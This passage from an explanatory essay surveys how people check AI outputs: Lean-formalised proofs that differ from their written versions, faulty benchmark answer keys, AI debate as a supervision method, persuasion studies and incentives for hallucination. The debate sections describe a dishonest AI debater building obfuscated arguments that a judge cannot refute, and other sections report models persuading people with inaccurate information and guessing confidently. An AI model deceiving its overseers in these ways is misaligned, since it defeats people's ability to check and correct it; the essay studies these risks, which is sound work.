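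Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model solved 300 of them and wrote convincing but flawed proofs for 2% of the other 3,700. Then 74 of the 374 apparent results, about a fifth, would be wrong, even though the model was seldom convincing when it failed. A Lean check would remove the flawed proofs wherever someone carried it out. To judge the unchecked proofs, a reader needs to know how often the model produces a plausible argument for something it hasn't proved.

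### A correct theorem with a different proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with the speed becoming infinite somewhere. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that such a flow can break down, and *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) contains a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

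That is a fair description of the theorem. It doesn't apply to the written proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate. They begin with a simple example. The polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, based on the factorisation

$$p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

which is wrong, as you can see by putting $x = 0$: the left side is 1 and the right side is $-1$. They asked for a translation of this argument into Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The code compiled, so someone who looked only at the result of the check might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

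Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the written paper bounds a function and its first $m$ derivatives using $m+4$ derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$, which makes it weaker, and its proof sums a different series. At another point, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs.

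The mismatch makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its intermediate results, because Lean may not have checked the step they rely on. They would have to check it themselves or find the version that Lean accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove in the paper that faithfully translating mathematical prose, which is often ambiguous, is in general harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's result, the theorem is about methods that must work in every case. It doesn't stop a competent mathematician from confirming that a particular definition means what she thinks it means.

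Outsiders sometimes can't check an AI's proof because it hasn't been published. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had produced a 1,147-page proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another famous open problem. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee first wants to be convinced that the proof is correct.

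### Mistakes in the answer key

Most tests of AI systems use a list of questions with known answers, as would Shulman's plan for choosing ways of reasoning by their record. These lists contain mistakes too. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare AI systems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Specialists had written the problems for this purpose, so carelessness about an unimportant test doesn't explain the errors.

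SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming tasks, each graded by automatic tests of the system's code. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these, or 82 tasks, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That means at least 16% of the full set had faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

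A faulty answer key distorts the scores of good systems most. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, someone who gets every question right will score 90%. A system that scores 95% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it had seen the key. The score of a weak system that gets half the questions wrong would change less. So as AI systems improve, a larger share of their apparent errors may be mistakes in the key, and the only way to find out is to check the disputed answers one by one.

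### Debate before a judge

When there is no answer key, two AI systems could debate the question while a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to check only one. The first system must state a total for each half of the receipts, and the two must add up to its claimed total. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is also wrong, and the second system points to a wrong one. The first system then divides that half in the same way. After ten steps, one receipt is left, and the judge compares it with the amount the first system stated. An honest system can state every subtotal correctly, so the receipt will match. If the first system lied about the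 total, a capable opponent will have led the judge to a receipt that the first system misreported.

Irving and colleagues proved that this method lets a judge with little computing power settle problems far harder than any she could solve alone. The proof assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly and that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A dispute must also break down into small questions that someone can answer. If Maya and Tom's AI advisers debated whether the surgeon may kill the visitor, they might soon reach the bare claim that killing him is wrong, and the judge would need to know already whether that is true.

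The assumption about computing power matters because a dishonest debater can construct an argument that both sides know is flawed, although neither can find the flaw. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it arose unplanned in early experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. A quick test shows whether a number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of a number that is the product of two huge primes. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one of her 100 statements is false. To win the debate he has to identify the false statement, which would take longer than the age of the universe.

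### Betting on the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice still breaks her claim into parts. Bob gives a probability for each part, and Alice picks one part and bets that his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that part until a person judges the last small claim.

In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 1% chance of containing the factor and that exactly one of them certainly does. If Alice picks a range and bets that 1% is too high, she gains one point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She doesn't know where the factor is, so she can't expect to win points from Bob.

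Their theorem has two parts. Whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits what she can gain, on average, and that needs only a certain amount more computing than hers. And an honest Alice wins against any Bob if she can answer every part of her argument and if the argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

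$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some modest number $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the published studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives $\rho = 4$. If an argument has ten steps and needs all of them, a 1% chance of error in each could mean up to a 10% chance that the argument fails, so $\rho = 10$.

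The procedure rejects a true claim when the only available arguments for it are unstable, because it can't distinguish such arguments from obfuscated ones. It is cautious in the same way as the ornithologist who won't say that all ravens are black.

The theorem guarantees that Alice, if trained this way, will answer correctly with a probability of more than $1 - 5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now stands for a small number that the trainers choose. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the theorem's conditions harder to meet. Training must reach an equilibrium in which neither system could do noticeably better by changing its strategy in the ways the theorem covers. Alice must also be able to answer every part of a stable argument on nearly all questions. The guarantee applies to questions like those used in training, and it treats the human judgement at the end of each debate as correct.

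The numbers are also discouraging. An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of times the argument is divided. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, that is 1/4,096, when the most anyone can win or lose is 1. The bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts at each step. This factor exceeds a billion when $q$ is 10. Real systems might need much less computing, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

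The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three of the six researchers found the error and fixed it.

### How judges do in practice

The theorems do not establish whether debate helps real judges, who get tired, hold prejudices and misunderstand things. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. In some of these experiments, the debaters could quote from a text the judge could not see, so the judges may have benefited mainly from the quotations.

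Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed that advantage in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI system solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judge that could see everything decided whether it was right. They tried five pairings of strong debaters with weaker judges. In three, adding the critic raised the judges' score for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

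Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairings where it failed, the judges tended to summarise the critic's objection as one more opinion and did less checking once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement brought no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The study also used only problems with answers that a computer can verify.

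*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment with human judges. The 507 participants judged statements on ten subjects that few of them knew much about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half started with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between a true statement and a false one. Some then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, in three turns of at most 100 words. Others instead questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements.

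| Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among people is statistically significant, but debate mainly helped them get rid of mistaken beliefs and left them not much more accurate than guessing, which would have given 50%. People who were very sure of their answers after the debate did better. In a pool of participants that included some who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. These confident participants made up just over a quarter of the pool.

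The results for AI judges were mixed. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the rise for GPT-5.2 and the collapse of Gemma, a much smaller model, probably were not. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate may be a workable way for people to supervise AI, but that nobody should assume it works with weaker AI judges. Anyone who wanted to use debate as a check would have to test it with their own judges on questions like their own, which is possible only where they have an answer key.

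### Votes and shared mistakes

An easier check is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* that this raised one early model's accuracy on school mathematics problems by about 18 percentage points. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes more often than it gets the right answer.

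Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost certainly be wrong. If a proof checker could recognise a correct answer, ten attempts would give an over 99% chance of finding one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this gap between voting and checking in *Large Language Monkeys*. After 10,000 attempts at each problem, the models they tested had found a correct answer to over 95% of a set of mathematics problems, but majority voting stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

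Different models tend to make the same mistakes, so asking several of them helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, which was Condorcet's condition. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another list, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

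Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key. If the official answer to a question is wrong and two good models both give the right one, the researchers will count a shared mistake. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in the collection behind the list of 71 models contain errors. Such errors might also explain the strangest cases in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, yet on one question all 37 models chose the same one, and on six more 36 of them did. Either the models had learned the same mistake or they were right and the key was wrong, and we can't tell which by counting the votes.

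A second model is still useful if its mistakes only partly overlap with those of the first. Suppose two models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on 88% of all questions, and about 3.4% of the answers they agree on will be wrong. That is about a third of the 10% error rate of one model alone. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 0.4%, so someone who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about eight.

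AI systems can also discuss their answers before they vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that most of the benefit attributed to such discussions came from the vote. In their mathematical model, each system's belief in the right answer is a martingale, which means that discussion can raise or lower it but doesn't improve it on average. This result depends on how the model represents discussion, since a system that points out an arithmetic slip gives the others something closer to new evidence.

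Carro and colleagues found that discussion could make judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The starting figure was low because the researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs. When the copies did not have to agree, judges in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved with discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. When the researchers combined people's individual answers, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Groups of people who discussed their answers after the debate were no more accurate than before that discussion.

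### When people use the help

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. It tended to lose accuracy when the task was to make a decision, and when the AI alone did better than people alone.

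For example, suppose an AI system diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly. A doctor reviews its answers and overrules it 15 times, correcting five of its ten mistakes but replacing ten right answers with wrong ones. That leaves 85 correct diagnoses, five fewer than the system made alone, even though she caught half its errors. To improve on the system, she has to be right more often than it is when they disagree.

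*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 50 doctors. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, and doctors with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

People without medical training may have trouble even before they judge an AI's answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Language models that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources of their choice. Some people who used the models left out important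 symptoms when they described the case.

All these results come from models that are now out of date. Newer models may generate better questions and so get more information from patients. They are also right more often, which makes it harder for a doctor to improve on their answers by overruling them and gives her less practice in recognizing when she should.

### Being convinced

A person who can't check an argument in any of these ways may still find it convincing. Ordinarily that is some evidence that its conclusion is correct, but how much depends on who is arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably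 more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000. The systems were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI system that was limited to human writing speed and message length. If the information is accurate, people may be right to change their minds. But earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the information is often inaccurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make what they said less accurate.

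When an argument convinces you, you can weigh that as evidence, just as you would weigh agreement among experts. Suppose a human expert would convince you 60% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. If you gave her claim a 50% chance of being true before she convinced you, you should now give it 67%. Now suppose an AI system would convince you 90% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong. If it convinces you of a claim you also gave a 50% chance, you should raise that only to about 55%, although you will probably feel surer than you did with the expert.

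## When is "I don't know" the right place to stop?

If an AI system's argument leaves you only 55% sure of a claim, you have little reason to answer yes or no. "I don't know" would be an honest answer. Whether you should stop there depends on why you don't know and how serious a mistake would be.

### Four ways of not knowing

Sometimes people don't have enough evidence yet. If 50 patients have taken a new drug and none has had liver failure, the rule of 3 puts the upper limit on the risk at 6%. That is far too high to call the drug safe, so more testing would help.

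Sometimes there is plenty of evidence, but it is evenly balanced. Suppose two witnesses, each right 80% of the time, disagree about whether a traffic light was red. If you thought red was 50% likely before they spoke, you should still think so. A third witness, equally reliable and independent of the others, would make one answer 80% likely. But it might be more useful to find out why the first two disagree, since one of them may have been looking at a different light.

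A probability of 50% can come from knowing almost nothing or from knowing a lot. Someone who thinks all biases of a coin are equally likely gives the first toss a 50% chance of landing heads. If the first ten tosses all land heads, she gives the next one a 92% chance. But if she had already seen 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, ten more heads would only move her from 50% to 50.05%.

Other questions have an answer that the available evidence cannot establish. In *Why Suspend Judging?*, the philosopher Jane Friedman (2017) gives the example of how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512. Historians might narrow the number down if they found kitchen accounts, but they will probably never know it exactly.

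Finally, a question may have no determinate answer. You can count 40 grains of sand and still not know whether they make a heap, and counting them again won't help, because the word "heap" may have no exact boundary. People could agree on a definition, but that would be choosing an answer rather than discovering one. Some philosophers, such as Timothy Williamson, think there is an exact boundary and that we can't know where it is. So it can be unclear whether a question has no answer or has one we can't know. Whether it is permissible for the surgeon to kill the visitor may be a question of this kind.

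"I don't know" is the wrong reply to a question that rests on a false assumption. Friedman asks, for example, what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Anyone who knows that Jefferson died before cars existed should say that he didn't have one.

### Do people who suspend judgement keep looking?

Sextus Empiricus divided investigators into people who think they have found the truth, people who think nobody can find it, and people who are still looking. He put the Pyrrhonists in the third group. They were skilled at countering any argument with an equally strong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this led them to suspend judgement and then brought them tranquillity.

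Grgić, in *Investigative and Suspensive Scepticism*, notes that many scholars think the Pyrrhonists couldn't consistently have kept inquiring while suspending judgement about everything. If suspending judgement had already made them calm, they seem to have had no reason to go on investigating. One possible reply is that people can be calm about a question and still want to know the answer, as they often are with an unfinished crossword.

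Friedman thinks that you suspend judgement on a question if and only if you are inquiring into it. She counts you as inquiring if the question is on your list of things to find out and you are alert to information that bears on it, even if you aren't doing anything about it now. One of her arguments is that suspending judgement and inquiring stop making sense at the same time. Once you learn that Jefferson had no Ferrari, it is as odd to suspend judgement about its colour as to investigate it. She also points out that we suspend a match because of rain only if we plan to resume it, and otherwise we cancel it.

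The main objection is that people can give up on a question without answering it. A detective who has followed every lead may conclude that she will never learn how a thief got out of a building. It seems that she should then suspend judgement and stop inquiring. Friedman replies that the detective can reasonably stay curious, and that this is enough to keep the question open.

That reply works well for the detective, but less well for someone who has thought carefully about Henry's custard, decided that nobody will ever know, and doesn't care. Friedman could say that this person has dropped the question and no longer suspends judgement on it. But if you asked them, they would still say that the evidence doesn't favour any exact number. That seems to be a considered answer, even if they wouldn't bother to read a newly discovered kitchen account.

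In *Being neutral*, the philosopher Matthew McGrath distinguishes three ways of being neutral: agnosticism, inquiry and suspension of judgement. Expecting better evidence tomorrow may be a good reason to put off judging, but it doesn't change what today's evidence supports. Archer's *The Attitude of Agnosticism* describes agnosticism as the appropriate response when someone has considered the evidence competently and it establishes neither that a claim is true nor that it is false. By that standard, a person can say "I don't know" and stop looking. Whether she should go on is a practical question about what she might find and what she would have to give up to keep looking.

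### Clifford's ship and James's reply

In 1877 the English mathematician William Clifford told a story about a shipowner preparing to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubted that it was safe, but talked himself out of his doubts by reasoning that it had always come home before. The ship sank, and he collected the insurance. Clifford held him responsible for the deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford added that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concluded that it is always wrong "to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

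James wrote *The Will to Believe* partly as a reply. He thought people may let their hopes decide, but only when the evidence can't settle the question and they face what he called a genuine option. A genuine option is an important choice that they can't avoid and in which both answers seem possible to them. The shipowner can't appeal to James, because he could have had the ship inspected. In one of James's examples, someone who refuses to believe that a new acquaintance likes her until she has proof will seem cold and may never get the proof. If she trusts that he likes her, she helps to make it true. James thought something similar might hold for religious faith.

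People who have to act don't always have to believe, which weakens James's argument. The woman can be friendly while unsure whether the man likes her. Clifford himself thought we often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, partly because acting is how we get more evidence. James could reply that friendship and faith don't work for people who hold back. That may be true, but the reply doesn't apply to cases like the ship, where believing it is seaworthy doesn't make it so.

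Clifford and James also disagreed about how bad it is to be wrong. Clifford feared that careless believers would make a whole society credulous. James thought that errors were not so terrible, since we will make some however careful we are. How much evidence is enough seems to depend on the case. The shipowner should have been very sure that the hull was sound, but he didn't need to be as sure that there were enough playing cards on board.

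### How sure is sure enough?

We can make this precise with a scoring rule. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when mistakes are worse. If your probability of being right is $p$, the score you can expect from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. So you should answer if you are more than $t$ confident, and otherwise say "I don't know".

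If $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Someone who is 80% confident can expect to score $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ and should answer. At 60%, she can expect $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and should abstain. If there is no penalty, $t$ is zero and she should always guess. As $t$ approaches 1, the penalty grows without limit, and the rule gets closer to that of the ornithologist who never risks a mistake.

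By 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow had worked out an early version of this rule for machines that read printed characters. Such a machine could reject a character instead of identifying it. Chow showed that it should do so whenever the probability that its best guess was right fell below a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection.

The rule works only if confidence is well calibrated. Suppose $t$ is still 0.75, and someone is right only 60% of the time when she feels 80% sure. She will answer because she expects to gain 0.2 points, but she will lose 0.6 on average. If she is right 80% of the time when she feels 60% sure, she will abstain and miss an average of 0.2 points each time. Good calibration alone doesn't make her useful. If she can only guess at random on yes-or-no questions and always says she is 50% sure, she is perfectly calibrated but will never answer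 when $t$ is 0.75.

We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by counting how often it rained on the days she gave an 80% chance of rain, but this method doesn't work for someone who is 80% sure that the surgeon must not kill the visitor.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that AI systems guess because their developers use tests with no penalty for wrong answers. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The researchers examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might give it less credit than a fair answer that contained factual mistakes. Developers choose and adjust models partly by their scores on such tests, so they end up favouring models that guess.

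The false answers, which researchers call hallucinations, begin earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated at this stage, the share of its answers that are made up will be at least about as large as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least about 20% wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear. Similarly, if many words in a sample of a person's writing occur only once, that person probably knows many others that the sample doesn't contain.

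A developer could avoid false answers by building a system that looks facts up in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know", just as the program checker abstains on hard cases. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model can answer every question correctly, because some are unanswerable, but that a model can abstain when uncertain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce guessing. They gave four leading models 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, then compared its two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The table compares this method with answering once. In both columns, the models abstained on the remaining questions.

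| Model | Single answer | After comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% right, 28% wrong | 61% right, 9% wrong |
| GPT-5 | 49% right, 44% wrong | 42% right, 14% wrong |
| Grok 4 | 49% right, 47% wrong | 36% right, 15% wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% right, 30% wrong | 34% right, 20% wrong |

The shares of wrong answers were calculated from the published scores and could be off by about a point because of rounding. For every model, the comparison removed more wrong answers than right ones. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

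Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in each question, for example that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer, which has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for a wrong one. When they did this, comparing two answers improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. With no penalty, abstaining is pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

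The experiment shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing they cause, because the researchers didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. They also admit that users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, so a model would usually have to infer that a mistake about a lift's maximum load is worse than a mistake about an acronym.

### How often models admit that they don't know

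Kalai and colleagues also compared two smaller models on the same questions. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on only 2.6%, got 20.6% right and got 76.8% wrong. A test that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made more than three times as many mistakes. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed nearly every time and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, so abstaining explains its lower score on the ordinary test.

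The four leading models generally abstained more often when the stated reward for abstaining was higher, but not often enough. With the equivalent of a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the comparison, so they would have done better to say "I don't know" every time. Their developers have since released newer models.

The AbstentionBench question set tests whether models decline to answer when they should. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes six reasons its questions may be unanswerable, such as a missing premise. The set also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. According to *EARS* (2026), the original AbstentionBench study found that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. *PhantomBench* (2026) adds that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.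 This decline fits Kalai and colleagues' argument if the training rewarded only right answers.

Models also express doubt in words, but this isn't a very good guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "probably". Of the answers with a hedge, 64.0% were wrong, compared with 40.2% of those without one. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, you could tell which was wrong by how doubtful they sounded about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

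Some questions in that study left out essential information, as "When did the war end?" does if nobody has mentioned a war. The models sometimes replied with a clarifying question, but only 27 of their 471 attempted answers pointed out the gap or stated an assumption.

Asking models to state their confidence as a number doesn't necessarily work better. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. Kalai and colleagues report that in mid-2025 no model answered more than 30% of them correctly, and that most had calibration errors above 70%, so their stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the questions were chosen from ones that earlier models got wrong. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when it had only been trained to predict text, and became less so after further training.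 So a model may contain useful information about its own uncertainty that doesn't show in its answers.

### Acting without an answer

A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has a bacterial infection still has to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Suppose the evidence doesn't support a single probability of infection, only a range from 20% to 60%. Suppose also that leaving an infection untreated does 9 units of harm, and giving the drug to someone who doesn't need it does 1 unit. If the probability of infection is $p$, withholding the drug does $9p$ units of harm on average and giving it does $1-p$, so giving it is better whenever $p$ is above 10%. The whole range is above 10%, so the doctor should prescribe the drug and doesn't need to narrow the range first.

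Now suppose the only suitable drug has worse side effects and does 6 units of harm if he doesn't need it. Giving it is better only if $p$ is above 40%, the middle of her range. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst average result is less harmful. Giving the drug does at most $6 \times 0.8 = 4.8$ units of harm on average, and withholding it does at most $9 \times 0.6 = 5.4$, so she would give it under this rule. Another doctor might use the middle value of 40%, at which the options are equally good. The range doesn't determine which rule to use, so it would help to learn more.

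We can decide whether to wait for more evidence by comparing the value of that evidence with the cost of delay. Suppose a clinic considering a scanner thinks there is a 60% chance that it will work well and bring in £100,000, and a 40% chance that it will lose the same amount. Buying it now would bring in £20,000 on average. If the clinic first waits for a trial that will show whether the scanner works well, and buys it only if it does, it would bring in $0.6 \times 100{,}000$, or £60,000, on average. So waiting is better if the delay costs less than £40,000.

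The clinic has less reason to wait if it can return the scanner. Suppose it can buy the scanner now, find out whether it works, and return it at a total loss of £10,000 if it doesn't. On average this brings in $0.6 \times 100{,}000 - 0.4 \times 10{,}000$, or £56,000, so waiting for the trial is better only if the delay costs less than £4,000. When people don't know which option is best, a choice they can reverse is often better than waiting or making one they can't.

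More evidence doesn't help with a decision if no possible result would change that decision. The doctor with the mild antibiotic would prescribe it whether the probability of infection was 15%, 90% or anything in between, so she has no reason to order a test that would leave the probability in that range. She can say she doesn't know whether the patient has an infection, treat him and stop investigating. A researcher who wants to understand the disease may still have good reason to do the test.

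### Hiding behind doubt

People can also use "I don't know" to avoid a conclusion they dislike. In a 1969 memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product". The company didn't have to prove that cigarettes were safe as long as smokers thought the question was open. Someone may think she is being cautious when she demands 99% certainty that smoking is harmful, but she is using a double standard if she accepts weak evidence that it isn't.

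The Pyrrhonists' skill carries a similar risk. If you can find an equally persuasive argument against any claim, you will suspend judgement on true and false claims alike. We can then learn little about the evidence from your inability to decide, because it results from your skill at arguing.

Saying "I don't know" also doesn't make the possible answers equally likely. You may not know whether a large asteroid will hit the Earth this year, but you should think it very unlikely. An adviser who won't commit to an answer can often still give a range of probabilities and say what evidence would change it. If she refuses even that, nobody can tell whether she has thought about the question carefully or just doesn't want to be wrong.

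Under the scoring rule, people lose out when they abstain unnecessarily. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, someone who is 95% sure and well calibrated gives up 0.8 points on average each time she abstains. A drug panel that always said "I don't know" would never recommend a harmful medicine, but patients would go without medicines that work.

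## Which practices make error less likely?

A drug panel that wants good medicines to reach patients has to give answers, and some of them will be wrong. Suppose 10% of its conclusions are wrong and a reviewer catches and corrects 60% of the errors, leaving 4% wrong. A second reviewer can reduce that figure only by catching errors the first one missed. If she also catches 60% of errors, independently of the first reviewer, 1.6% of the conclusions will still be wrong. But if she has the same blind spots, as similar AI models often do, she will miss the same errors and the figure will stay at 4%.

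Most pairs of checks fall between these extremes, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. For example, half the errors might be slips that every reviewer notices, and the other half subtle mistakes that each reviewer notices 20% of the time. One reviewer still catches 60% of errors, but a second reduces the share of wrong conclusions only from 4% to 3.2%. After ten reviewers, about one conclusion in 190 is still wrong. If all errors had been equally easy to spot, ten reviewers would have left about one in 95,000. So once a few people have read the panel's report, a different kind of check will probably improve it more than another reader would.

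### Keeping score

Events show whether forecasters were right, so checking their work doesn't depend on a reviewer. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to predict world politics. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the winning group ran on its own forecasters.

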